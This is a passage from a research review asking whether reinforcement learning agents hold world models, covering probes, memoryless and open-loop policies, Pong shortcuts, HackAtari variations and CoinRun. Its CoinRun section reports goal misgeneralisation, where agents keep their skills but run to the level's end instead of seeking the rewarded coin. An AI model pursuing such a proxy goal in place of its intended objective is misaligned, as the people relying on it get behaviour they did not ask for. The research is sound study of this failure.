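Allchin edited agents' features to test whether the agents use a state that a probe can decode. Each edit moved the features in the direction the probe associates with a different state, and Allchin checked whether the agent switched to the action suited to that state. Seven agents trained to predict the true state switched in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for edits of the same size in random directions. Five agents trained only by reward to end on 101 switched in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits, and two of these five responded no more to the state edits than to random ones. A probe may therefore decode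 information that has little influence on what the agent does.

#### A similar gap in language models

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a language model that has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. They defined the belief-action gap as the value lost by not taking the best action for the agent's own estimated belief:

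R = maxₐ E[g(next state after a)] − E[g(next state after the chosen action)].

Here the expectation is over the belief that a probe decodes, and g is the value of a state to the agent, inferred from its choices. Before the model wrote out any reasoning, probes could decode whether it held the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on new states. After reasoning, this accuracy fell to about 89%, and accuracy for the exact position fell from 35% to 13%. The belief-action gap also shrank, from 0.467 to 0.268, so the model's actions became more consistent with its decoded beliefs even though the state became harder to decode.

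Allchin also adapted the automaton tasks for language models, using Qwen2.5 models that had to choose symbols without writing out their reasoning. The main experiment used the k = 7 counter with eight-symbol episodes, in which the model controlled each step with probability 0.8. Allchin calculated that an agent that remembered only the most recent symbol could earn 0.71 of the best reward on this task, rising to 0.76 with the last two symbols and 0.96 with the last four. An agent could therefore get close to the best reward without keeping track of the whole sequence.

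In five of six training runs, the model reached at least 0.95 of the best reward at some point but did not stay there. Allchin saw no case of high reward with the probe at chance. The probe could already decode the state before this training, with an accuracy of 0.87 against a chance level of 0.14, so training would have had to erase this information to produce such a case. Probe accuracy did vary widely. In one run, two high-reward checkpoints only 15 updates apart had probe accuracies of 1.00 and 0.46. In other runs, the reward collapsed below that of random play while the state remained decodable.

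### Relevant and irrelevant parts of the belief

In an earlier study, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) found that the agents that play best tend to hold more information about the state. They trained recurrent networks to estimate action values, then measured the mutual information between the networks' memories and the correct beliefs. To estimate it, they trained another network to detect any dependence between the two, so the information did not have to be encoded linearly.

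One task is a T-shaped maze. A sign at the start shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end. The agent then walks along a corridor of identical-looking cells and has to turn the right way at the junction. A maze of length 50 has 51 positions and two possible treasure locations, so the state carries log₂ 102, or 6.67, bits. The best networks held about 6.5 bits of information about the state, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return. Information and return were correlated at 0.82 over the course of training. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60 in two other versions of the maze and in two mountain-climbing tasks where the agent gets only a noisy altitude reading.

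The 5 bits were observed in these networks, but the task does not require them. An agent needs only one bit of memory, for the treasure's location, because it can see when it has reached the junction. A network that encoded its position exactly but retained nothing from the sign would hold 5.67 bits and turn the wrong way half the time. Tracking position was still useful to these networks because they were learning values, which depend on the distance to the treasure.

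Later work also distinguishes how much information about a belief is encoded from how useful that information is. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compares ways of encoding beliefs for an agent and finds that an encoding from which the belief can be reconstructed well is not necessarily a good input for control. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that a recurrent agent needs only the gradient of the value function, which describes how the value would change if the state changed slightly. When they trained agents on reward alone in a stabilisation task, most of the agents' memories held no more information about this gradient than a linear readout of the true state would provide, and the agents needed an extra training objective to encode more.

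Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether a variable's relevance to the task affects how much information about it the networks' memories hold. They added one or four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. As training went on, the memories generally held more information about the original task's state and less about the added variables. This fits the theory of state abstraction and implies that a probe for an irrelevant variable should do worse as an agent improves.

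The separation was incomplete. With four irrelevant variables in the maze, a GRU still held more information about them than about the relevant state, because four drifting variables contain so much information. One other network type never gained information about the relevant state in that version, and it also failed to reach a high return. Both trends continued in the GRU long after it had learned the optimal policy, so a measurement of what a successful agent represents can depend on how long it kept training after it succeeded.

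## Good performance without memory or without sensing

When a probe fails to find the hidden state in an agent, the information might still be somewhere that nobody looked. Studying agents without memory or without sensing largely avoids this problem. A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, and an open-loop policy ignores observations altogether. If either performs well in a task with a hidden state, it does so without inferring a belief from its history of observations.

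Rodney Brooks defended this way of building agents in his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation". He built mobile robots from layers that each connected sensors to motors for one activity. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from nearby obstacles, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. No layer kept a map of the room. Brooks argued that a robot can sense the world whenever it needs to, so a stored description adds little and soon goes out of date. He also thought that any central representation was something observers read into the robot's behaviour, which is close to the position that Virgo and colleagues later formalised. His robots stored a few values, such as timers, so they were not strictly memoryless.

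Brooks's argument works only if an agent's sensors provide the relevant information when the agent needs it. When they don't, how much performance the agent loses depends on the task.

### When the current observation is enough

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look the same to the agent. Action A earns R points in one state, and action B earns R points in the other. The right action also moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R points and leaves the agent where it is. The table gives the total reward for R = 1 when each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%.

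| Policy | Reward at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state and acts on it | 1 | 10 |
| Alternates between A and B | 1, except perhaps at the first step | 8 or 10 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 on average | 0 |
| Always takes the same action | −1, except perhaps at the first step | −8 or −10 |

Raising R widens every gap in proportion, so confusing just two states can reduce an agent's return by any amount. A stochastic memoryless policy can outperform every deterministic memoryless policy by any margin, and can still fall short of the optimum by any margin.

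An agent following the alternating policy needs to remember only its last action and doesn't need to observe anything. After at most one mistake, the last action also determines the current state, so the agent's one bit of memory encodes the state even though the agent has never observed it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Cifuentes, gives an example in which a memoryless policy does better by tossing a coin than by following a fixed rule. Two of the three states look alike, and the third is the goal. The agent must take one action in the first state and a different one in the second to reach the goal. A fixed memoryless policy takes the same action in both, so it never gets there. A policy that tosses a coin at every step is certain to get there, given unlimited time.

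How much longer the agent takes without a memory depends on what a wrong action does. If a wrong action does nothing, the agent needs two tosses on average to leave each state, so it averages four steps, while an agent with a memory takes two. About 1% of the time, the memoryless agent takes more than ten steps. If a wrong action in the second state sends the agent back to the first, the average rises to six steps.

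The extra steps an agent needs without memory can grow quickly with the number of look-alike states. In a row of ten such states, an agent that remembers where it is takes ten steps. A coin-tossing agent takes 20 steps on average if wrong actions do nothing. If every wrong action sends it back to the start, it takes 2,046 steps on average, because it needs ten correct tosses in succession.

#### Finding good memoryless policies

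Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best fixed memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Even the best such policy can perform very poorly. In an example from Kaelbling (1996), an agent looking for a printer takes an infinite number of steps on average under any fixed memoryless policy.

These results describe worst cases, and many tasks are easier. *Effect of Eligibility Traces on Finding Optimal Memoryless Policies* (Loch and Singh, 1998) showed that Sarsa(λ) efficiently finds the best fixed memoryless policy in several problems from the research literature. Sarsa(λ) uses eligibility traces, which pass credit for a reward back over many earlier steps.

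In an example from Singh and colleagues, two situations lead to states that look the same, but a payoff of 2 reliably follows from only one of them. A method that looks one step ahead gives both situations the same value because the next states look identical. A memoryless agent may therefore fail because of how it learned, even though a good memoryless policy exists.

Research on this search continues. A method from van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, improves a policy one time step at a time. It scores action a after observation o at time t as

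Q̄ₜ(o, a) = Σₛ αₜ(s | o) Qₜ(s, a),

where αₜ(s | o) is the probability that the state is s given that observation, and Qₜ(s, a) is the expected reward from then on. Changing the action at one step changes which states lie behind each later observation, so the method has to update these probabilities before it improves a later step. The expected reward never falls during the search. The search ends with a policy that no change at a single time step can improve, although a better one may exist. Since the policy can differ from one step to the next, the agent also needs a clock.

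van Zuijlen and Antunes also cite a 2023 study by Cohen and Parmentier, who computed memoryless policies for a large collection of partially observed problems. In 60% of them, the policy came within 20% of the best value that any policy could achieve, even one with unlimited memory. In the other 40%, either the search missed a better memoryless policy or the problem really did require memory.

Researchers disagree about how often randomness helps. Several earlier studies, including *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* by Williams and Singh, reported that random memoryless policies outperformed fixed ones. Van Zuijlen and Antunes think Cohen and Parmentier's results cast doubt on how general this finding is.

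### How much memory is worth

A task can be partially observed even if knowing the full state would not change what the agent should do. In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose a more useful criterion, calling a task memory improvable if agents with more information about the state outperform agents with less, when all else is roughly equal. In Battleship, for example, one agent might see only whether its last shot hit, while another sees a record of all its shots. The difference between their scores measures how much a perfect memory would improve the first agent's performance.

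The gap can be small because the hidden part of the state hardly affects the best action. For a single decision, the value of learning the state is

Σₛ b(s) maxₐ Q\*(s, a) − maxₐ Σₛ b(s) Q\*(s, a),

where b is the agent's belief. This is the average reward from taking the best action in each state, minus the average reward from the best single action for all of them. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, going left is worth 10 and going right 9, and in the other, left is worth 9.8 and right 10. An agent that always goes left averages 9.9, and one that knows the state averages 10, so the information is worth only 0.1. If left were best in both states, it would be worth nothing.

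The gap can also be small because, in practice, the hidden part of the state can be estimated from the observation. When a robot walks with a regular gait, each posture tends to occur with similar joint velocities, so the joint positions indicate roughly how fast the joints are moving, even though they do not determine it.

#### Walking robots with part of the state hidden

Tao and colleagues compared agents on simulated robots whose full state consists of positions and velocities. They hid either the positions or the velocities and trained a memoryless agent and a recurrent agent on the partial observations. They also trained a memoryless agent on the full state.

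The recurrent agent beat the agent with the full state more often than not, for example on the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker when it could see only positions. Memory itself can't explain this advantage, because an agent that sees the full state has nothing to gain from its history. Tao and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the type of network. For some tasks, they later gave the full-state agent a recurrent network as well, because it performed better with one.

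Two of the tasks, Walker and the two-legged HalfCheetah with only velocities visible, were memory improvable after this change. The agents with memory did better than the memoryless agent with the same observations, but worse than the agent with the full state. This makes sense, since an agent can estimate a velocity from a few recent positions but has to add up a long series of velocities to work out a position.

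These results make a memoryless agent's success harder to interpret. If it does as well as an agent with memory, the hidden state may not matter, or the agent with memory may have been trained badly. Tao and colleagues found that memory helps in Battleship, although results on another benchmark had implied that it doesn't. They attribute such discrepancies to differences in training settings and test methods.

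### Walking without observations

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the policy's observations altogether. In their agents, each joint of a simulated robot follows a wave,

qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where qᵢ is the target angle for joint i, aᵢ sets the size of the movement, bᵢ its centre, and φᵢ its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, which allows a leg to swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds.

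The formula doesn't depend on what the robot is doing, so one could calculate every target before the robot starts to move. Raffin and colleagues tuned the numbers with CMA-ES, a search method that tries many settings and compares the total reward from each. They compared the results with those of several learned agents, including soft actor-critic (SAC), a strong method for robot control, and DDPG, an older one. Each learned agent trained for a million steps.

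| Task | Open-loop | Open-loop, three times the training | SAC | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 4,514 | 796 | 265 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 |
| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 240 | 334 | 25 |
| Walker | 1,508 | 2,500 | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 |

(The paper gives PPO the same score and the same standard error on Hopper and Walker, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

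The open-loop policy clearly performed well only on Swimmer, a jointed chain that moves by undulating, where it beat every learned agent. On the other tasks, it scored 23% to 47% as much as SAC with the same amount of training. Even these scores overstate its performance, because the standard reward in Ant, Hopper and Walker includes a point for every step without a fall, up to 1,000 per episode. A robot that stood still could come close to the open-loop scores on Ant and Hopper.

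#### Noise, pushes and a real robot

Raffin and colleagues then added noise to one of the robots' sensors or made it fail. SAC's performance fell rapidly, while the open-loop policy, which uses no sensors, was unaffected. A version of SAC trained with the noise learned to ignore the sensor and performed much better. The ordinary SAC agent had therefore come to depend on an input it didn't need.

By contrast, pushing the robots at random with a force of 5 newtons, about 50 times per episode, lowered the open-loop policy's scores too. The policy can't correct for a push, and it keeps moving the legs as before even if the robot falls over.

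Raffin and colleagues also tested SAC and the open-loop policy on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with springs in its joints. SAC reached 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the real robot, because its rapid, jerky commands did not transfer to the hardware. The open-loop policy reached 0.55 in simulation and 0.36 on the real robot, and the latter was the fastest walk recorded for this robot.

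#### How open the loop is

The simulated robots need torques rather than target angles. A simple controller supplies them using the formula

torque = kₚ(target angle − actual angle) − k_d × actual speed,

where kₚ and k_d are constants. The policy doesn't sense the joints, but this controller does. Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the environment, since real robots usually accept target positions. They suspect that additional waves could replace it, but they did not test this.

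An open-loop policy may also contain information about the state, even though it doesn't sense it. In a steady gait, the phase of the waves correlates with the body's posture, much as the alternating agent's last action correlates with the hidden state, so a probe could probably predict the joint angles well from the phase. This works only while the body stays in step with the waves. A push moves the body without affecting the phase, so the phase no longer indicates where the legs are.

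### Memorised action sequences in Atari

In the original version of the software that runs Atari games for research, every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which stores the histories it has visited in a tree and follows the best one found so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

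Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions, the random repeats that Norton later used, to discourage such solutions. In their tests, each step had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, so the chance that ten successive changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. They compared the Brute with DQN, a standard method that uses a neural network to estimate action values. Each agent played for 50 million frames.

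| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky actions | DQN | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. Once actions became sticky, it lost at least 60% of its score on every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. The Brute's result on Freeway is low even for an agent that ignores the screen, since Norton's agent with no live units scored 21.1 by always moving up.

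A memorised sequence of actions works in a deterministic game with a fixed start because the step number determines the state. The agent's position in the sequence is therefore a complete, though unusual, representation of the state. According to Machado and colleagues, methods like the Brute still perform well when each game begins with a random number of idle steps, because everything after that remains deterministic.

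### Blind agents that remember

In other tasks, an agent without vision needs memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in digital copies of real houses, then tested them in new houses. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can detect a wall only when a step forward changes its position less than it should, which a single observation cannot show.

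The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Without memory, success fell to nearly zero. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 metres on average. Shortening a trained agent's memory might hurt its performance simply by putting its network in an unfamiliar situation, so Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents with limited memories from the start. Agents trained with a 256-step memory, the longest limit the researchers could train with, still performed worse than agents with unlimited memory.

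The memory contained information about obstacles. A linear probe predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50% for guessing. A more powerful decoding network reconstructed a floor plan of the area around the agent's path. The plan's overlap with the true one, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, averaged 32.5%. The overlap averaged 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. Some of the detail must come from what the decoder had learned about houses in general, but the comparison with the untrained network suggests that the agent's memory supplied much of the rest.

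To test whether another agent could use this information, Wijmans and colleagues trained a second agent to make the same journey starting with the first agent's final memory. It took shortcuts and skipped many of the first agent's detours. Its path efficiency, which compares its route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The memory accounts for only part of this improvement, since a second agent that started with an empty memory did about 13 percentage points worse than one with the full memory. This is still stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that an agent can use the information to navigate.

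The agents did not develop such maps under all conditions. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates learned the shortest routes there. It succeeded every time in that house but never in new ones. Wijmans and colleagues also found no conclusive evidence of floor plans in the memories of agents with depth cameras, even though they received more information. The researchers suspect that vision allows simpler solutions. Even the blind agents' memory was selective, and a decoder had more trouble recovering where an agent had been during a detour than during the rest of its journey.

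### Whether the model is somewhere else

Defenders of the good regulator claim can reply, with some justification, that memoryless and open-loop agents depend on a model in the designer, the body or the training process. Raffin and colleagues chose waves because they already knew that walking is rhythmic, and they acknowledge that their method relies on such knowledge. The springs in their robot and the controllers in its joints also help it move. The basic version of van Zuijlen and Antunes's method uses the environment's exact transition probabilities to produce a policy that is only a table of observations and actions. The Brute's tree records what followed each action, so it models the part of the game that the Brute has explored, but replaying the best action sequence doesn't require the tree.

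An agent's memory can also be outside its policy. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small world in which an agent has to press a button to turn off a force that pulls it down, and then fetch a cookie. The agent can't see whether the force is on, so no memoryless policy is optimal. If the agent can write a single bit and read it back with its next observation, a memoryless policy can solve the task perfectly. An agent that keeps notes and consults them has a memory, so a search for information missing from the policy has to include those notes.

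The reply is less convincing when the model existed only in the designer's mind or during training, because the finished agent can neither use nor update it. Anyone who gives the reply in these cases accepts that an agent can perform well without containing a model while it acts. The remaining claim is about how good policies come about, and it is similar to Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone who designs a regulator has to model the system. Even this weaker claim is doubtful, because CMA-ES tuned the waves using only the total reward from each episode and never estimated a transition probability.

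Another version of the reply is that the tuned numbers are themselves the model, since they fit the robot so well. The sample code for Swimmer uses a frequency of 0.62 cycles per second, which reflects something about the robot's body and its surroundings. But a frequency doesn't give the probability of any next state, so it isn't a world model as Richens and colleagues define one. If every number that suits an environment counted as a model of it, every successful agent would have one, and researchers could no longer use the claim to decide what to look for inside an agent.

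## Agents that rely on shortcuts

An agent may also perform well by using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but no longer does when the task changes slightly. Researchers look for shortcuts by training an agent, changing one feature of its environment, and testing the agent again without further training. This test shows what the agent's performance depends on, which a probe does not.

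### The opponent's paddle in Pong

The built-in opponent in Atari Pong moves its paddle toward the ball's height, so the two are nearly always level. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports a correlation of 0.996 between the two heights, sampled every ten frames over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent could therefore place its own paddle by following the opponent's and ignore the ball.

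Delfosse and colleagues built agents whose decisions people can read, and then noticed the agents relying on shortcuts. These agents take a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and pass the results to a decision tree that chooses the action. In Pong, the tree compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle is the more reliable cue because the ball flickers.

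Delfosse and colleagues then tested ordinary neural networks. PPO agents trained on screen images averaged 16.4 points. When they made the opponent invisible but left its play unchanged, the agents did no better than random players, who lose by about 20.7 points. The decision-tree agents and several DQN agents failed in the same way.

An agent doesn't need the opponent's position to play well. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects before training, the decision-tree agents averaged 17.5 points, about the same as the 17.2 averaged by agents that had this information. The agents trained without this information also played well when the opponent was invisible.

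*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai et al., 2025) tested more agents in a version of Pong where the opponent stands still while the ball moves toward the agent.

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
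| Novice humans | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

(M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are variants of DQN. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of a game at once.)

A score of −15 means losing 21 to 6, so most of these agents still won a few points, while a random player wins hardly any. IMPALA lost only three points, but it was weaker than most of the others in the ordinary game.

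#### Other opponents

Neuwirth and Riley encountered the shortcut in a version of Pong they wrote themselves, described in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), before Delfosse and colleagues called it previously unknown. Agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball were often winning after about 6,000 rounds. When the opponent instead moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from it, an agent never scored more than 15 points in 10,000 rounds of training. The winning agents played no better than chance against this second opponent or a human.

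Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle because the ball was hard to see. They increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6, and an agent trained with the larger ball could compete with a human. Agents may therefore be less likely to learn the shortcut when the variable they need is easy to read from the screen.

The opponent also seems to affect what a probe can find. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained some DQN agents against the built-in opponent and others against earlier versions of themselves. They fitted linear probes to the last layer to predict, up to 30 steps ahead, the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side. R² was 0.41 for the agent trained against the built-in opponent, and 0.55 and 0.57 for agents trained with two kinds of self-play. On a court 82 pixels high, these scores correspond to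 typical errors of about 17, 15 and 14 pixels, while always guessing the average height would give an error of about 22. The difference is modest, and He and colleagues did not probe an untrained network for comparison, but the result is consistent with the idea that an agent learns more about the ball when the opponent is a less reliable cue to it.

### Why importance maps did not settle the question

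Two studies of Pong agents produced very different importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's output. Such maps may therefore not be a simple way to check whether an agent uses the ball.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made their maps by blurring one small patch of the current frame at a time and measuring how much the policy changed. The importance of the patch around pixel (i, j) is

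S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

where I is the sequence of frames so far, I′ is the same sequence with that patch of the latest frame blurred, and π is the list of numbers from which the network computes its action probabilities.

Greydanus and colleagues trained a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not reach. As the ball approached the agent, the saliency map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle. After the kill shot, it highlighted almost only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that works because the ball and the opponent move predictably.

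PPO and DQN agents could not return the ball once the opponent was invisible. Yet the maps that Delfosse and colleagues made for such agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a player who follows the ball and aims it past the opponent.

Each map may be right about its own agent, because the agents differed in architecture and training. But neither kind of map could have shown what the agent used the opponent for, because a map shows only that a region affects the output, not what information the network takes from it. A good player has reason to watch the opponent, so a bright patch on the opponent's paddle would not lead a researcher to suspect a shortcut.

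Blurring one patch at a time can also miss inputs that an agent depends on. If the ball and the opponent's paddle indicate the same height, a network that uses both may hardly change its output when only one is blurred. The agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied also had a memory, and their method blurred only the latest frame. The memory could still have held the ball's path from earlier frames, so the agent may have been using the ball even if the patch over it is dark.

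Saliency maps can expose a shortcut when the cue is somewhere the agent shouldn't need to look. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert agent, and added "hint" pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's preferred action. Control agents received random hints. Both groups reached human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed which agents were using the hints. The Pong shortcut is harder to expose this way because the misleading cue is an ordinary part of the game.

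### HackAtari: easier versions of familiar games

Blüml and colleagues extended the Pong test to a collection of altered Atari games called HackAtari. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers' software overwrites the console's memory during play. For example, to freeze the Pong opponent, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading for the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value.

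The collection has more than 200 variations, and the main experiment used 32 of them across 17 games. Earlier robustness tests often made games harder, so a lower score could simply reflect a harder task. Blüml and colleagues mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, such as stopping the traffic in Freeway or changing the colour of a boxer.

They tested the six methods in the Pong table, although C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. All the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames with sticky actions. To measure the effect of a variation, Blüml and colleagues subtracted the score of random play from the agent's score in each version and calculated

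change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M and R are the agent's score and the random score in the original game, and M′ and R′ are the same scores in the altered one. DQN was 39.6 points above random play in ordinary Pong but only 5.6 above it when the opponent stood still, a change of −86%. An agent at −100% has lost its whole advantage over random play.

#### The human comparison

To check that the changes didn't make the games harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 of the games, each with one variation. Of the 160 who finished, 128 remained after exclusions for reasons such as technical trouble or giving up. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15.

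People improved on 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The table gives the median change in score for each kind of player across the 15 variations, calculated from the study's average scores.

| Player | Median change |
|---|---|
| C51 (10 games) | −100% |
| PPO | −98% |
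| i-DQN | −96% |
| DQN | −95% |
| M-DQN | −92% |
| IMPALA | −83% |
| Novice humans | +99% |

The contrast between people and agents is striking, but the human scores somewhat overstate how well people adapt. Participants always played the altered game last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They were also beginners with plenty of room to improve. A sample information page from the study describes the change, which suggests that participants knew what to expect, while the agents had no such hint. In Space Invaders, moving the player's protective shields by three pixels cut PPO's score from 1,406 to 1,158, but this was still four times the human score of 287. The study is good evidence that most of the variations are no harder for people, but weaker evidence of how much better people adapt than agents.

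#### The agents that lost least

IMPALA lost more than half its advantage over random play in 10 of the 15 games, yet its average score across all the variations stayed above expert human level. This is partly because the expert scores come from the original games, and some variations make points easier to get. In the altered version of Asterix, even random play scores about nine times as much as before, and IMPALA's score rose from 3,543 to 240,218. Blüml and colleagues think IMPALA's training procedure probably made it more robust, but IMPALA also used a more complex network than most of the other agents.

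The agents that start from a list of objects and choose actions with a decision tree were least affected by changes to the games. Their human-normalised score fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. But some of them scored lower to begin with, averaging 21 points in ordinary Breakout compared with 391 for PPO agents trained on images. Agents with other object-based inputs coped well with new colours but still failed after most changes to how a game works. Providing a list removes errors in recognising objects, but an agent can still learn to use the wrong one.

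### CoinRun: running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a shortcut that affects what an agent aims for. CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

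The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. The agents' behaviour is also evidence about what they represent. Obstacles vary from level to level, so an agent has to detect them to succeed in training, but it did not have to detect the coin.

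Langosco and colleagues also compared the future reward that the agents' critic estimated for 950 images, some with a coin and some without. The coin made no discernible difference, but the estimates were much higher near the end of a level. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor was apparently following the rule "move right", while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so the two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

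#### How much variety removes the shortcut

Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to go for the coin if just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and reported that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of a level could find it anywhere in the level. The networks could therefore use the coin's position, but had not learned to because going to the end of the level worked just as well. Slight variety was not enough in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner. Those agents kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

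#### Reading the scores

An agent that ignores the coin will often pick it up by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved, only slightly more than the 55.50% of a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, makes a broader criticism of how researchers measure performance on new levels. Keshari trained agents on 200 CoinRun levels and tested them on 100 new ones, with the coin in its usual place. The agents averaged 5.72 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but 3.57 when they always took the most likely action. Random play scored 3.28, so the same networks can look reasonably competent or barely better than random, depending on how the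 tester selects their actions.

These agents trained for only 8 million steps, and the gap between the two testing rules should be small for an agent that is nearly certain of its actions. Still, the result is a reason to check the testing rule before blaming a shortcut. Delfosse and colleagues tested their agents with deterministic actions, which could have affected the size of the drop in Pong. HackAtari follows one of Keshari's recommendations by measuring random play in both versions of each game.

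### Fragile vision or a missing variable

An agent's score can drop after a change to the game even if the agent had the variable people expected it to use. It might represent the ball's position accurately on ordinary screens but fail to recognise a ball of a different colour. Comparing variations helps to distinguish this kind of failure from a missing variable. Each cell below gives the score in the original game and then in the altered one, from Blüml and colleagues.

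| Variation | What changes | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | colour | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| River Raid, new colours | colour | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Breakout, red bat and ball | colour | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout, red bricks | colour | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | movement | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
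| Freeway, cars stopped | movement | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |

The colour variations leave the rules and the positions of objects unchanged, so the collapse in Boxing is evidence of fragile vision. It is almost no evidence about whether the network represented the boxers' positions in the ordinary game. In River Raid, the agents did worse than random play, which scores 1,476 with the new colours. Misreading the screen could explain this, since it might make a network steer consistently into the riverbank. Merely lacking a useful variable would give the network no obvious reason to do worse than chance.

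*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) supports this reading. When both boxers changed colour, the scores of agents trained on ordinary images fell to about −2. Agents trained on inputs that marked the objects' locations, in any of several formats, still scored between 77 and 100.

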